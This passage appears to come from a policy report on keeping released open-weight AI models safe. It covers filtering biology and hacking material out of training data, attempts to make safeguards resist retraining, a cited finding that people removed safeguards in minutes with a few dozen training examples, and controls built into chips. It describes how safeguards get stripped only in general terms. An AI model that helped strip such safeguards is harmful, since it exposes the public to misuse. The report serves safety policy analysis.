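Casper and colleagues review mixed results from filtering, which worked against biological knowledge in some models but not in gpt-oss. One successful filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training, which would be under 10²⁴ operations for a model at California's threshold. But it also discarded many harmless documents, which could matter more to a developer than the extra computing.

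Casper and colleagues conclude that removing material on an entire scientific or engineering field from training data can create lasting safeguards, but that filtering has worked less well for narrower scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxicity. A broad filter also removes more of what honest users want. Filtering out virology, for example, makes a model safer to publish but less useful for developing vaccines.

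Filtering training text suits biology better than hacking. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specialised facts and laboratory methods, and a developer can leave out the papers that contain them while keeping the rest of the model useful. Hacking relies on skills that programmers need every day, such as reading code and noticing mistakes, so removing everything that teaches them would ruin the model for programming and for defence. A model can also improve at hacking through practice, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 its new cyber skills by training an existing model further on tasks, which filtering the original training text would not have prevented.

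Even in biology, a filtered model may infer some of the information removed from its training data. Casper and colleagues describe evidence that language models can infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of information, and nobody yet has a reliable theory of which abilities a given set of data will produce. A user might also supply the missing papers in a prompt. So a developer should test what a person can do with the filtered model, as well as what the model knows.

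### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers can also try to train a model so that retraining it for harmful uses fails or takes much longer, but the results so far are poor. Gomes cites a 2025 finding by AISI that people could remove safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

Better methods would gain time, but only until someone removes the safeguards and shares the altered model. Suppose a new safeguard would take most criminals a year to remove, but a skilled group can do it in three weeks. If the group posts its altered copy online, anyone can get the unprotected model after three weeks.

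Filtering and stronger safeguards both fail if another developer publishes an equally capable model without them. Hedlin therefore suggests that the United States develop such methods and share them with China, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. He also wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers who deliver open-weight models that meet set standards for performance and safety. The money would give those developers a reason to filter, but Chinese developers would need their own reasons to adopt the methods. They seem more likely to do so for biology, where filtering would lose them few customers, than for programming, where it could lose them many.

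Gomes would instead put controls in the chips that run the models, for example by requiring proof of what a chip is running before it can start a large job. Even after the weights are public, this could limit attacks that need hundreds of agents. It would do little about chips people already own or small models that run on ordinary computers, and a country that makes its own chips could leave the controls out.
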